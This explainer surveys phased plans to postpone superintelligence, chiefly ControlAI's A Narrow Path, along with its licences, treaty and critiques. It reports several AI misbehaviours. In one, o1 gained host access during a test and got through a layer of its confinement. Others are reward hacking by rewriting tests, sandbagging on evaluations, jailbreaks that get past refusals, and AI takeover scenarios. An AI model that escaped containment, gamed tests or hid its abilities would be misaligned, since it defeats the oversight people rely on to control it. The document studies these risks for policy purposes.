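# Phased plans to postpone superintelligence while bounded AI builds safety and stability

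## What is a phased plan for superintelligence?

A phased plan for superintelligence is a proposal to hold back the most powerful kind of artificial intelligence for years or decades while people keep using more limited AI. They would use that time to make the world safe enough to decide later whether to go further. AI researchers, campaigners and philosophers have published several such plans since 2022. The planners disagree about how long to wait and how much AI to leave running, but they use the same terms and mostly make the same argument.

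### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, individually and collectively, at nearly every intellectual task. A chess engine that beats every living player does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A system that did better research than every biology laboratory and wrote better software than all the world's programmers could reasonably qualify. Definitions differ slightly. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, uses the threshold of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) requires being substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

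Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at about human level across all cognitive domains. They expect AGI to come first. They want development to stop before any AGI that could do AI research by itself, since such a system might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. So a plan to postpone superintelligence may have to postpone some less capable systems too.

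Bounded AI is AI whose makers deliberately limit its capability, generality or freedom to act so that people can oversee it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) argues for a similar kind of AI, which he calls Tool AI. It stays a controllable instrument because it is not highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. His least troubling examples include an auction-bidding bot, which acts on its own but knows only auctions, and a small language model, which will discuss anything but has little skill and no independence. Another is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, which is extremely capable at one board game.

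Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a program until it passes its tests, a misaligned assistant might instead rewrite the tests so that anything passes. Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, and Scher and colleagues report that current models still do it despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

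A sovereign is a superintelligence that acts in the world on its own judgement, without waiting for human approval. For example, a sovereign given the goal of ending malaria might raise money, hire firms and release modified mosquitoes over half a continent without consulting anyone.

The interim phase is the period in which people hold superintelligence back and build the conditions for a later decision. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the non-profit AI Futures Project, it runs from an agreement between the United States and China in 2029 until 2040. An exit condition specifies what must be true, or who must agree, before the phase may end. The public statement that Hardin reproduces includes both kinds. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until experts' findings have produced "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong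 public buy-in".

### Genies, sovereigns and doing things in order

The word "sovereign" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted powerful AIs into what he called castes. *Superintelligence 15*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, defines an oracle as an AI that only answers questions, a genie as one that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign as one that acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-range objectives. One member of the group offered present-day analogues: a search engine for the oracle, a satellite-navigation assistant for the genie, and an automated trading system for the sovereign. As the trading system suggests, a sovereign need not be dangerous or especially clever. An AI that did an office job would count, but the debate over phased plans is about superintelligent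 sovereigns.

A genie and a sovereign differ in how often people can intervene. A genie's owner can reconsider after each command, whereas a sovereign's maker may have to get the objective right before switching it on. Bostrom did not think the distinction was sharp, because a genie with a broad enough command has to make thousands of decisions on its own before it stops to wait for another, and either type might offer a preview of what it intends to do. He also thought each type could more or less emulate the others, so they represent different approaches to control rather than different levels of power. He did not think it was obvious how to rank them by safety, partly because a genie's safety depends on who gives the commands.

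*Superintelligence 15* raises a doubt about the preview. If a genie has misunderstood its owner's values without realizing it, it will not know which details of its plan to point out, and the owner could unknowingly approve a disaster. Oversight also takes time, so a closely supervised AI may lose out to unsupervised competitors.

Still, the distinction suggests first building systems that stop and wait, and leaving the question of a sovereign until people better understand what they would be asking for. davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposes a similar order, with a "stop-gap" AI that forestalls catastrophe while others work out the philosophy that more ambitious alignment would need.

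A second source is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before taking irreversible steps. *What is existential security* describes it as the middle phase of the philosopher Toby Ord's three-phase strategy for humanity. Humanity would first reach a state where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflect, then act on the results.

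### The argument the plans share

The argument starts from how little researchers understand modern AI models. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. It emerges from hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which an automated training process adjusts. When something goes wrong, there is no faulty line to correct, and nobody can install a goal by editing the weights directly. Researchers can find and activate some features inside a model, but most of how it works remains opaque. Scher and colleagues also point out that developers have not solved the easier problem of making models reliably refuse forbidden requests, since users can still craft inputs, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. They think a field that has not solved this is not on track to control something far more capable. They present these points as intuitions rather than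 a full defence, and for their purposes it is enough that success is far from guaranteed.

A mistake with a superintelligence may be irreversible. Scher and colleagues accept that AI brings many other dangers, among them mass unemployment, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police-state surveillance. These might be unprecedented catastrophes, but humanity would probably survive them. If an AI permanently disempowered humanity, however, nobody would be able to correct the mistake. The AI could then cause human extinction deliberately, for instance to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival.

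In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, put the risk at 20% the same year. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25% chance of something going wrong on the scale of civilisation. These estimates are opinions, and they do not all concern the same event, but the argument requires only that the true figure is not tiny. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

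Someone who thinks alignment is easy could still want more time before superintelligence. Some of the planners worry about irreversible mistakes even if alignment succeeds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that the outcome depends on more than alignment. If AI compressed a century of technical progress into a decade, people would have to settle questions about new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds faster than their institutions can work. The paper illustrates this by imagining twentieth-century history at ten times its real speed. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. AI 2040 raises a related concern, that a handful of people would for some months control the only superintelligences in existence and could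 use them to take over the world.

Limited systems, by contrast, fail in ways that people can correct. As a member of Bostrom's reading group observed, automated trading systems have lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The firms that own them can still switch them off and rewrite them. "Correctable" here means that humanity as a whole can recover, even if the victims cannot. The harms that Scher and colleagues call survivable include attacks with engineered pathogens.

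The planners therefore conclude that people should build and use the correctable systems first and postpone the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote Plan A with five others, gives the simplest argument for this in Axios' *First look*, which is that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

That conclusion depends on three further premises, and a reader could accept everything said so far about the danger and still reject any one of them.

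- The line can be drawn. Regulators need a workable test that separates the AI they leave running from the AI that leads to superintelligence. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, as Scher and colleagues concede, and a doubter can add Bostrom's remark that whoever is able to build a good oracle can probably build a generally capable AI as well.
- The line can be held. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Someone who thinks that governments will cheat, or will never sign, denies this premise.
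- The interval gets used. A wait in which nobody learns anything ends with the same danger it began with. A critic might hold that bounded AI is too weak to help with the hard problems, or that governments would let the years go by.

### Four kinds of proposal, and the plans

Newspapers tend to report every proposal of this sort as a call to "pause AI", though there are at least four different kinds.

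A pause of fixed length ends after a set time. The standard example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

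A prohibition that lasts until conditions are met has no end date. The institute's October 2025 statement calls for one, but its signatories disagree about how to describe it. One of them, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023 and described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings are fair, because the prohibition could end soon or never, depending on whether and when someone meets the conditions.

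Three of the plans belong mainly here:

- *A Narrow Path*. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, published this plan in October 2024 for ControlAI, a campaign group. They want to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, and they attach two later phases to the prohibition, one for international stability and one for building AI that stays under human control.
- *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, issued the current version of his essay in March 2025. He would have people refrain from building AGI and develop Tool AI in its place.
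- The MIRI draft agreement. Scher and colleagues published the full text of a model treaty in November 2025, with the United States and China at the head of the coalition. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until development can go ahead safely, potentially for decades, and leave current AI in use.

Under a slowdown with a capability cap, companies keep building stronger AI systems, but only up to a limit that the parties to an agreement raise in steps. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its version, AI 2040's *Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which companies in several countries scale up slowly and openly. *Plan A* calls itself "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction".

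A description of a society to aim for differs from a phased plan because it does not by itself require anyone to stop. The philosopher William MacAskill introduced the word "viatopia" in *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) for an intermediate state from which a society is likely to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers head for before they know where they are going. He thinks a clear idea of viatopia should help to decide, among other questions, whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

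The Open Agency Architecture, which the researcher David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) posted in December 2022, fits none of the four. It is an engineering design for an AI that would itself help end the acute risk period, when someone could build an uncontrolled superintelligence and nothing reliably prevents it. In March 2024 he marked the draft as largely outdated and pointed readers to its successor, Safeguarded AI, a programme he had begun at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research.

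## What does A Narrow Path forbid in its Safety phase?

The only goal of the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, called Phase 0 or Safety, is to ensure that nobody can build superintelligence for the next 20 years. Miotti and colleagues want countries to pass the necessary laws immediately, and they promise success only "with correct execution".

Andrea Miotti, founder and director of ControlAI, explained the choice of 20 years in an October 2024 podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He calls the number a forcing function because it makes planners check whether their measures would hold for 20 years, rather than settle for a feeling that the measures would help. He also thinks governments need about that long to build new international institutions and a new science of intelligence. ControlAI expected superintelligence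 within three to 15 years, so the measures would have to hold well past the date when someone would otherwise have built it.

Under Phase 0's four conditions, no AI may improve other AIs, be able to break out of its environment, be "unbounded", or surpass people at general tasks. ControlAI later proposed making these conditions law in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a 2025 brief for lawmakers, and in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the American government. ControlAI wants people to keep building what it calls "tool" or "narrow" AI, for uses such as cancer research and national security.

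### No AIs improving AIs

This condition protects the other three. Miotti argues that an AI that can redesign AIs offers a way around any limit a government sets. He also fears an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve one another too fast for people, who barely understand today's models, to follow.

A Narrow Path forbids found systems from improving found systems. ControlAI coined the term "found systems" for AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand. ChatGPT is a found system because automated training set its weights. A payroll program is a written system, since a person chose each rule and another person can read it. The condition covers only found systems because programs have been improving other programs for decades, and forbidding all of that would also ban a lot of harmless software. People may still improve AIs themselves, and hand-written code may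 still optimise other hand-written code.

For Miotti, using GPT-4 for considerable help in developing GPT-5 would clearly be banned, while using a tool to record and transcribe a meeting would clearly be permitted, even if it were a meeting of AI developers. He also excludes from the ban AI that helps design computer chips, although better chips speed up AI too. In less clear cases, the test is whether an AI has had "a major role" in the research, which an assistant that corrects typos in the code has not. To enforce the rule, companies would adopt protocols and teach employees that handing AI development to AIs is dangerous, and courts would settle the edge cases.

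Critics think the line will end up either too strict for anyone to adopt or too loose to matter. Many programmers now have an AI draft functions that they could write themselves more slowly, and then edit the drafts. It isn't obvious how much time the AI has to save before its role becomes major, and companies that depend on research would test that limit every day. The critics also doubt that the condition adds much, because they consider an accidental intelligence explosion controversial and think other measures would do more to stop malicious developers.

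ControlAI answers the first complaint by pointing to its definition of found systems, which it says limits the rule to a very small share of AI activity and leaves most software alone. But as one critic pointed out, ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI model today are found systems. ControlAI is right that most software would escape the rule, but the burden would fall almost entirely on the companies that build found systems, and those companies use found systems in that work. Miotti conceded in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were already speeding up their engineers this way. The practice has grown since then, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes frontier companies' systems as increasingly automating parts of their own development. A strict version of the rule would therefore burden these companies much more now than when ControlAI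 proposed it.

Read literally, the ban would even cover reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for making chatbots helpful. Developers usually train one network on people's ratings and then use it to grade another's answers, so one found system is improving another. A regulator might call that a minor role. ControlAI's 2025 papers don't settle the question, since they drop the term "found systems" and say only that AIs should not improve other AIs, "particularly those not directly written by humans".

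The complaint that the condition is redundant seems weaker. Regulators under this plan would judge AI largely by the amount of computation that goes into it. If an AI discovers a more efficient way to train models, developers can build more capable models without exceeding the legal limit. The condition is meant to slow that down, but it lacks a workable definition of "major".

### No breaking out

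The second condition is that an AI must not be able to get out of its environment, meaning the machines, files and networks that its developer intends it to use. The danger is again that one failure cancels the other safeguards. Miotti compares the environment to a prison cell, which is useless if the prisoner can open the door.

While developing the policy, Miotti thought an AI might break out quite soon, but he did not expect an example as early as September 2024. That month, OpenAI published a safety report on its model o1. Testers had given o1 a hacking exercise that involved finding hidden text on another computer, but a fault in the set-up meant the exercise could not be solved as intended. By Miotti's account, o1 gained high-level access to the virtual machine that hosted the exercise, started a new environment there and solved the problem inside it. It got through one layer of its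 confinement but never left the server. People disagree about whether this counts as breaking out, which Miotti sees as a reason for outside inspectors, rather than the company, to decide such cases.

The condition would ban a model that can get past the barriers around it if its developer can neither remove that ability nor contain it. It would allow, for instance, a model that answers employees' questions from a firm's manuals and has no access to any other system.

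The prohibition also covers some AIs that use only the access they have been given. ControlAI would let the regulator forbid access to outside systems "even with authorisation" if it judges the scope unsafe. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, imagined an assistant with permission to use someone's email and calendar, and wondered whether it could buy itself more computing power from Amazon. A regulator could forbid that assistant's access even though the user had granted it.

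Docker also asked whether a law is necessary, since no company wants to lose control of its product. Miotti answered that everyone has an incentive to avoid extinction, yet companies that acknowledge the risk are still building the technology. An AI with free access to everything is more useful in the short run, so companies also have an incentive not to contain it. He thinks legal liability would help, but he wants compulsory rules as well.

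ControlAI's two papers word this condition differently. The submission to the American government says AI systems "must not escape", a rule that a developer breaks only once a system has escaped. The brief for lawmakers says they "must not be able to escape", so a developer has to show in advance that escape is impossible, which is very difficult for a model that is good at hacking. In the interview, Miotti puts the burden of proof on the company, which fits the brief's stricter wording.

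### No unbounded AIs

ControlAI calls an AI "unbounded" if its developer cannot predict its abilities. Engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will carry before they build it, but AI developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. They may still be discovering new abilities a year after they release it, and nobody can guard against an ability they don't know about.

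To meet the condition, a developer needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case must address what ControlAI calls capabilities of concern, and a developer without one may not build or release the system. Miotti's easiest example of a permitted system is a neural network that looks for cancer in medical scans. It was trained only on such scans, outputs only text and cannot run code, so its makers can say with some confidence that it won't hack anything. He makes the same argument for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A general-purpose model would be banned if its developer could not show that it would refuse, or be unable, to help with a biological weapon.

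Docker suggested that this amounts to a ban on general systems. Miotti disagreed, saying that developers could in principle bound a general system too, but "it just hasn't been done". He would leave the method to developers, who might learn to read the model's internal workings well enough or guarantee that the training data contained no chemistry. He would accept that guarantee as proof if the model had not worked out any chemistry from the rest of the data. That condition would be hard to verify, because developers would need to understand the model much better than they do now.

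The requirement that systems be bounded may be the most demanding of the four conditions, although the ban on AIs improving AIs has drawn more criticism. If nobody had bounded a general system by 2024, that year's popular chatbots would have failed the test for any dangerous ability they had. Miotti also expects society to automate the vast majority of labour at current rates during the 20 years, without superintelligence. It is hard to see how this could happen if the general models that would do most of the automating can't get a safety case. Either regulators would accept much weaker evidence than a bridge-builder provides, or the interim phase would have much less AI than he suggests.

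### A limit on general intelligence

The fourth condition forbids superintelligence directly. ControlAI writes that AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". This rule would ban a single system that did better research, wrote better software and argued more persuasively than the best people, but it would allow AlphaFold, which outperforms every biologist at one task and can't do anything else.

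Nobody knows how to measure the quantity that this condition limits. Most people would agree that a mouse is more intelligent than a flower and a flower more intelligent than a rock, but Miotti points out that no scale can show GPT-4 to be equal to two people or ten mice. He thinks such a scale can be developed. Temperature also lacked a proper scale until experimenters built instruments for it a few centuries ago.

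Meanwhile, regulators would rely on benchmarks of general ability and on compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model. Researchers have found that models improve fairly smoothly as developers add compute, a pattern described by scaling laws. Developers can use these laws to predict that ten times the compute will produce a stronger model, but not at what point the model will program as well as a professional or start to talk people into things, which a regulator would want to know before training starts.

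Critics of this kind of ban say its definitions are too vague. "Human intelligence" could mean that of an average person or of the best expert in each field, and "general tasks" could mean almost anything. A company's lawyers could argue for years about what counts as a general task, but they would have little room to dispute the numerical thresholds used in arms control. For example, nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and missile export rules single out rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

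ControlAI would have an AI Safety Board set the thresholds and revise them as the technology changes, with advice from a group of scientists. Miotti adds that every law has edge cases, however precisely it is written. That is a fair defence of a licensing threshold, which the board can correct the next year, but a weaker defence of the prohibitions themselves. ControlAI wants criminal penalties for breaking them, so developers need to know beforehand what is illegal. And if superintelligence is as dangerous as ControlAI believes, there may be no chance to correct a court's mistake in allowing a project.

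### The three licences

The 2025 brief adds a licensing system run by a national regulator, which ControlAI proposes creating from the AI safety institutes that several governments already have. The system uses two units, FLOP for the number of arithmetic operations in a computation such as a training run, and FLOP/s for the number a machine performs each second.

- A training licence, for anyone who wants to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The applicant submits a plan for managing the risks, including how to shut the system down.
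- A compute licence, for cloud companies and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s. They have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- An application licence, for developers who build products on a licensed model.

A data centre running at the second threshold, 10^17 FLOP/s, would need a little over three years to perform 10^25 operations. Anybody who wanted to finish a run of that size in a few months would therefore need a facility well above that threshold, and its operator would be responsible for knowing who they were.

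Suppose a company wants to build an assistant for hospital doctors and plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its application for a training licence includes a description of how it would switch the model off. It then rents space in a data centre that performs 10^19 FLOP/s, where the run takes about five weeks at full speed. The operator, who holds a compute licence, checks the company's identity before letting it start.

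Halfway through, the engineers want to leave an older model running overnight to redesign the training method. A Narrow Path forbids this because an AI would be improving another AI, though they may use the same model to correct their spelling. After training, they find that the new model can escape its test environment. They must remove that ability or contain it. They must also give the regulator a safety case showing, for example, that the model won't explain how to culture a dangerous virus.

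The product itself needs an application licence. Under the American version of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the company declares what the assistant is for and which sector will use it. If the company later releases a similar tool for nurses, with no significant gain in capability, approval is automatic, though health regulators may still want to review it. If it upgrades the assistant to plan laboratory experiments, approval is no longer automatic. ControlAI designed this licence partly to stop companies from building a dangerous general model and then seeking permission for only one harmless use.

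If the company cheats on the four conditions, the regulator can take away its licences, delete its AI systems and seek criminal charges. In extreme cases, *A Narrow Path* would also let regulators dissolve a company and auction its assets.

*A Narrow Path* relies on the cloud provider or the developer to shut a model down in an emergency. One reader objected that both would lose money by doing so and might hesitate. The reader suggested giving the regulator the switch and letting companies sue if it used the switch needlessly. Under the 2025 brief, the AI Safety Board could order a shutdown, which partly addresses the objection. But the board would still depend on someone else to carry out the order unless the chips contained controls that a regulator could operate, which the plan anticipates.

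### Progress outside the data centres

Licences of this kind cover large computers, but a small team can discover a better algorithm on smaller ones. With that algorithm, models below the threshold can do what only models above it could do before. A critic of *A Narrow Path* called this the plan's main weakness, and every plan with a compute cap shares it to some degree.

Miotti acknowledged the problem to the Future of Life Institute, calling compute the best proxy available but still only a proxy. He gave two examples of its limits. The first is the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which showed developers how to divide a fixed amount of computation better between model size and training data, improving performance a great deal with no extra compute. The second is o1, which gets some of its ability from computing for longer when it answers a question. A limit on training doesn't count that computation.

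A Narrow Path relies on defence in depth, meaning several safeguards that don't all fail together. The four prohibitions apply to every AI system, including those too small to need a licence, so a team that trains a dangerous model on unlicensed hardware has still broken the law. The regulator would have the authority to act but wouldn't know where to look, because below the licensing thresholds there are no applications to review and no licensed operators checking customers. It would probably hear about a violation from an employee, or only when the model was released, which might be too late. For small projects, Phase 0 is therefore much closer to an ordinary criminal law than to a system that makes superintelligence impossible to build.

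### What the red-teaming sprint found

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, a group that runs short research competitions, held a policy sprint in which entrants tried to find the plan's weak points. Reviewers commented on the entries, and two of the plan's authors also gave feedback on at least one.

Gideon Daniel Giftson T examined each of the six policies of Phase 0. According to the copy of this entry in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, the definitions were vague, the policies on AI capabilities lacked a sound technical basis, and the licensing system treated developers inequitably. The plan also made no provision for extreme surprises and gave states too little reason to sign its treaty. The entry proposed oversight starting at chip manufacture, and a moratorium on general AI until researchers have better tools for analysing it. It concluded that even with these changes, nobody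 could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. The reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and highlighted its points about missing incentives and sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately performs badly on a test. Sandbagging is a particular problem for the limit on general intelligence, because a model that hides its abilities could pass every benchmark the regulator sets.

Another entrant asked how Phase 0 would work in China. The plan calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", which a one-party state is unlikely to grant. Local officials might also protect a successful AI company in their region. Officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution to protect their factories until the central government sent its own inspectors. A company could also train several models that each stay below the compute threshold, then merge them into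 a stronger one. The entrant thought some of this was fixable and suggested copying China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators answer to the Party but international inspectors also visit.

A short competition can't show that a policy would fail. The entrants argued from precedent and their reading of the plan, and nobody tested a licence or an inspection. Still, both entries identified the problem of incentives through different arguments, and the reviewer agreed with the first entry. Phase 0 asks governments to restrain their own companies from the start, but the plan's provisions against states that break away come only in Phase 1.

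## How does A Narrow Path get from Safety to Stability and Flourishing?

Phase 1, Stability, adds a treaty and international bodies so that the national limits of Phase 0 survive competition between countries. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists work out how to build much more powerful AI that people can still control.

### The treaty and its inspectors

The first aim of Phase 1 is non-proliferation. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that every extra country or group with a dangerous system adds another chance of an accident or an attack, and makes countries that have accepted limits question why they should keep to them. He would therefore stop developers from publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful models. He understands why people fear global surveillance, but he thinks proliferation would lead to more of it. If every house contained a nuclear weapon, people could only be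 safe if someone watched every house. Restricting a few data centres now would intrude much less. This argument holds only while dangerous AI needs large data centres, and the Phase 0 licences depend on the same assumption.

The treaty would create an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The commission would monitor the world's stock of computing power and check that each member runs a licensing system and enforces the safety conditions. Members could also check on one another. Miotti's earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), committed states only to negotiate in good faith over such an organisation.

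Miotti thinks the nuclear model suits AI because computing power resembles uranium. Data centres are large and expensive, and very few companies can make the chips inside them. He grants that an AI agent, unlike a warhead, acts on its own and can anticipate what its overseers will do.

Inspectors could start without new technology. Data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity. The plan would also cap the total computing speed of each one, which gives inspectors a breakout time, the arms-control term for how long a cheat would need to turn a legal stockpile into a weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cap is 10^20 FLOP/s and a dangerous training run takes 10^28 FLOP. A data centre at the cap would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years. Its owner could finish sooner only by smuggling in more chips, which inspectors might notice.

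But if researchers found a training method ten times as efficient, the same data centre could finish in under four months. Someone could also cheat by secretly linking ten data centres, which would achieve the same result if the links were fast enough. When Docker raised this possibility, Miotti answered that training across distant sites is inefficient. He relies on monitoring and sanctions to address the remaining risk.

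Miotti's preferred tool is a chip that monitors its own use. It could check that a training run is authorised and that the developer's licence is still valid, and measure how much computation the run has used. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the technology that such halts would need, and assessed A Narrow Path as one of the few plans detailed enough to examine. They gave a high grade to tracking chip shipments and periodically inspecting data centres, which face no technological hurdles. Monitoring through the chips themselves got a low grade, which they reserve for tools without a working prototype. The commission could therefore start with shipping records and site visits, but the chip-based monitoring Miotti wants would take years of engineering.

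Members would sanction countries that broke the rules or tried to get around them. Miotti believes the alternative to cooperation is war, because a country that could not persuade a nuclear power to stop building superintelligence would have to force it to. He wants to try cooperation first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a course between cooperation and war, in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage destabilising AI projects.

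Miotti cites the IAEA, the treaty against biological weapons and the rapid bans on human cloning as evidence that cooperation can work. These precedents are weaker than he suggests. Critics of AI treaties point out that major powers have never clearly restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States could give up biological weapons partly because it had nuclear ones, and human cloning had little military value.

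### GUARD

The main reward for joining is access to the work of GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. This joint laboratory would have security like that of a national defence programme. Its staff could do more advanced AI research than would be legal for private companies, and signatory countries would receive the results once GUARD had shown them to be safe.

Miotti thinks GUARD would ease competition between governments, because one with a share in the joint project has less reason to start its own, which might accidentally produce superintelligence. He also worries that whoever first automates large amounts of labour will gain enormous economic and military power, and he wants a credible commitment to share it.

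Docker asked how this would look to Nigeria, which might expect its economy to grow faster outside the treaty. He also doubted that the benefits would arrive, since a discovery useful in medicine may also be useful in weapons. Miotti accepted that misuse would remain a problem. He imagined a more powerful AlphaFold that covers most of chemistry and biology. It wouldn't itself be a threat, but somebody could use it to design a new pathogen. GUARD might therefore release some results only to the governments of participating countries.

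That is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the offer less attractive. Nigeria would have to trust GUARD's managers not to withhold the most valuable results as too dangerous. Miotti did not say in the interview who would make that judgement, and the plan's published summary contains no voting rules.

One reader of the summary described the plan as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with a ban on competitors and more attention to international stability, which seems a fair description of its structure. A closer precedent may be the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed giving an international authority control over the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that others have proposed a similar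 international monopoly on advanced AI research. Rivals of the country with the best AI today would have a similar reason for suspicion, because that country would start with an advantage.

Miotti can reply that GUARD, unlike a race to build the most powerful system possible, is meant to build controllable AI without crossing into superintelligence. But GUARD's researchers would need to know how close they were to superintelligence. They could learn this from the science planned for Phase 2, but GUARD opens in Phase 1. For some time, then, the world's most advanced legal AI research would proceed without a reliable way to tell when to stop. This looks like a more serious problem than the resemblance to the Manhattan Project.

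Another objection applies to joint laboratories in general, which people often call a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that the Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects using the label, for anything from testing models to building them. The essay argues that without a pause, a joint laboratory would become one more developer, two or three generations behind the leaders, and it calls for an inspectorate like the IAEA instead. GUARD avoids this problem if the restrictions on everybody else come first. If governments funded the laboratory but put off the restrictions, which would be politically easier, the objection would apply in full.

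The idea of a single project has defenders outside ControlAI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks merging the leading AI efforts into one highly secure and transparent project would have many benefits, and in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* he asks people to explore the option more seriously. The reader who made the Manhattan Project comparison suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions, as companies do, so that the industry would accept it more readily and the laboratory would work faster. That might help with recruitment, but investors would also bring back some of the commercial pressure that GUARD exists to remove.

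### Why would a state join, and stay?

Miotti's first answer is that the danger itself is an incentive, because if superintelligence threatens everyone, a government that helps prevent it protects its own citizens. Critics reply that even if a mutual moratorium would make all states better off, each might still have a reason to cheat.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this dilemma formally as a choice superpowers make between racing and a moratorium. The payoffs depend on, among other things, each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the outcome is. In this model, a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, and is more likely to do so the worse the state thinks losing control of AI would be. The conditions under which it does so currently appear limited, though the paper finds signs that this is changing. Miotti's first answer therefore works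 for governments that already share his fear, while other governments would need GUARD or the threat of sanctions.

The entrant in the 2025 policy sprint who studied China described four levels at which the treaty could fail after China had signed it, and said that fixing the problem at one level would not fix it at the next.

The first is the national regulator, which in China could come under pressure from the central government, local governments and companies. The entrant imagines small concessions at first, such as one under-reported training run or one test on which a model deliberately did badly. Eventually a company could be close to superintelligence while the regulator either didn't know or was helping to hide it. China's attempt to regulate its power sector independently in the early 2000s and the events around the Ant Group's planned share sale in 2020 suggest that formally autonomous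 agencies aren't always autonomous in practice. China also tends to enforce its existing AI rules in uneven campaigns that follow state or Party priorities.

Even a good regulator would depend on local officials, whose superiors reward them for growth and investment. The entrant cites the under-reporting of smog in Hebei and Shandong as a precedent. There are early parallels in AI, where less developed regions already back their own champions, such as the AI company iFlytek in Anhui and the cloud computing centres in Guizhou. Local officials could delay inspections or filter the information that reaches the regulator. They could do the same for the cloud companies that must identify their customers and carry out emergency shutdowns.

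A Narrow Path borrows the idea of internal compliance committees from Western firms in industries such as pharmaceuticals. The entrant doubts that such committees would restrain a Chinese AI company. The Chinese retailer Pinduoduo released apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rivals' apps, and its internal oversight was too weak to prevent this. The technical limits are also getting easier to evade. The Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 were catching up with much larger Western models while using far less training computation.

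Finally, the national government could change its mind. As long as China can't make enough advanced chips, it has a reason to comply, because it wants access to foreign markets. Once it can supply itself, it would lose less by leaving the treaty. The United States is already in that position. If either country backed a laboratory that skirted the rules, the other would probably respond in kind and the treaty would collapse. The entrant expects this to be the biggest obstacle to any sufficiently ambitious AI treaty.

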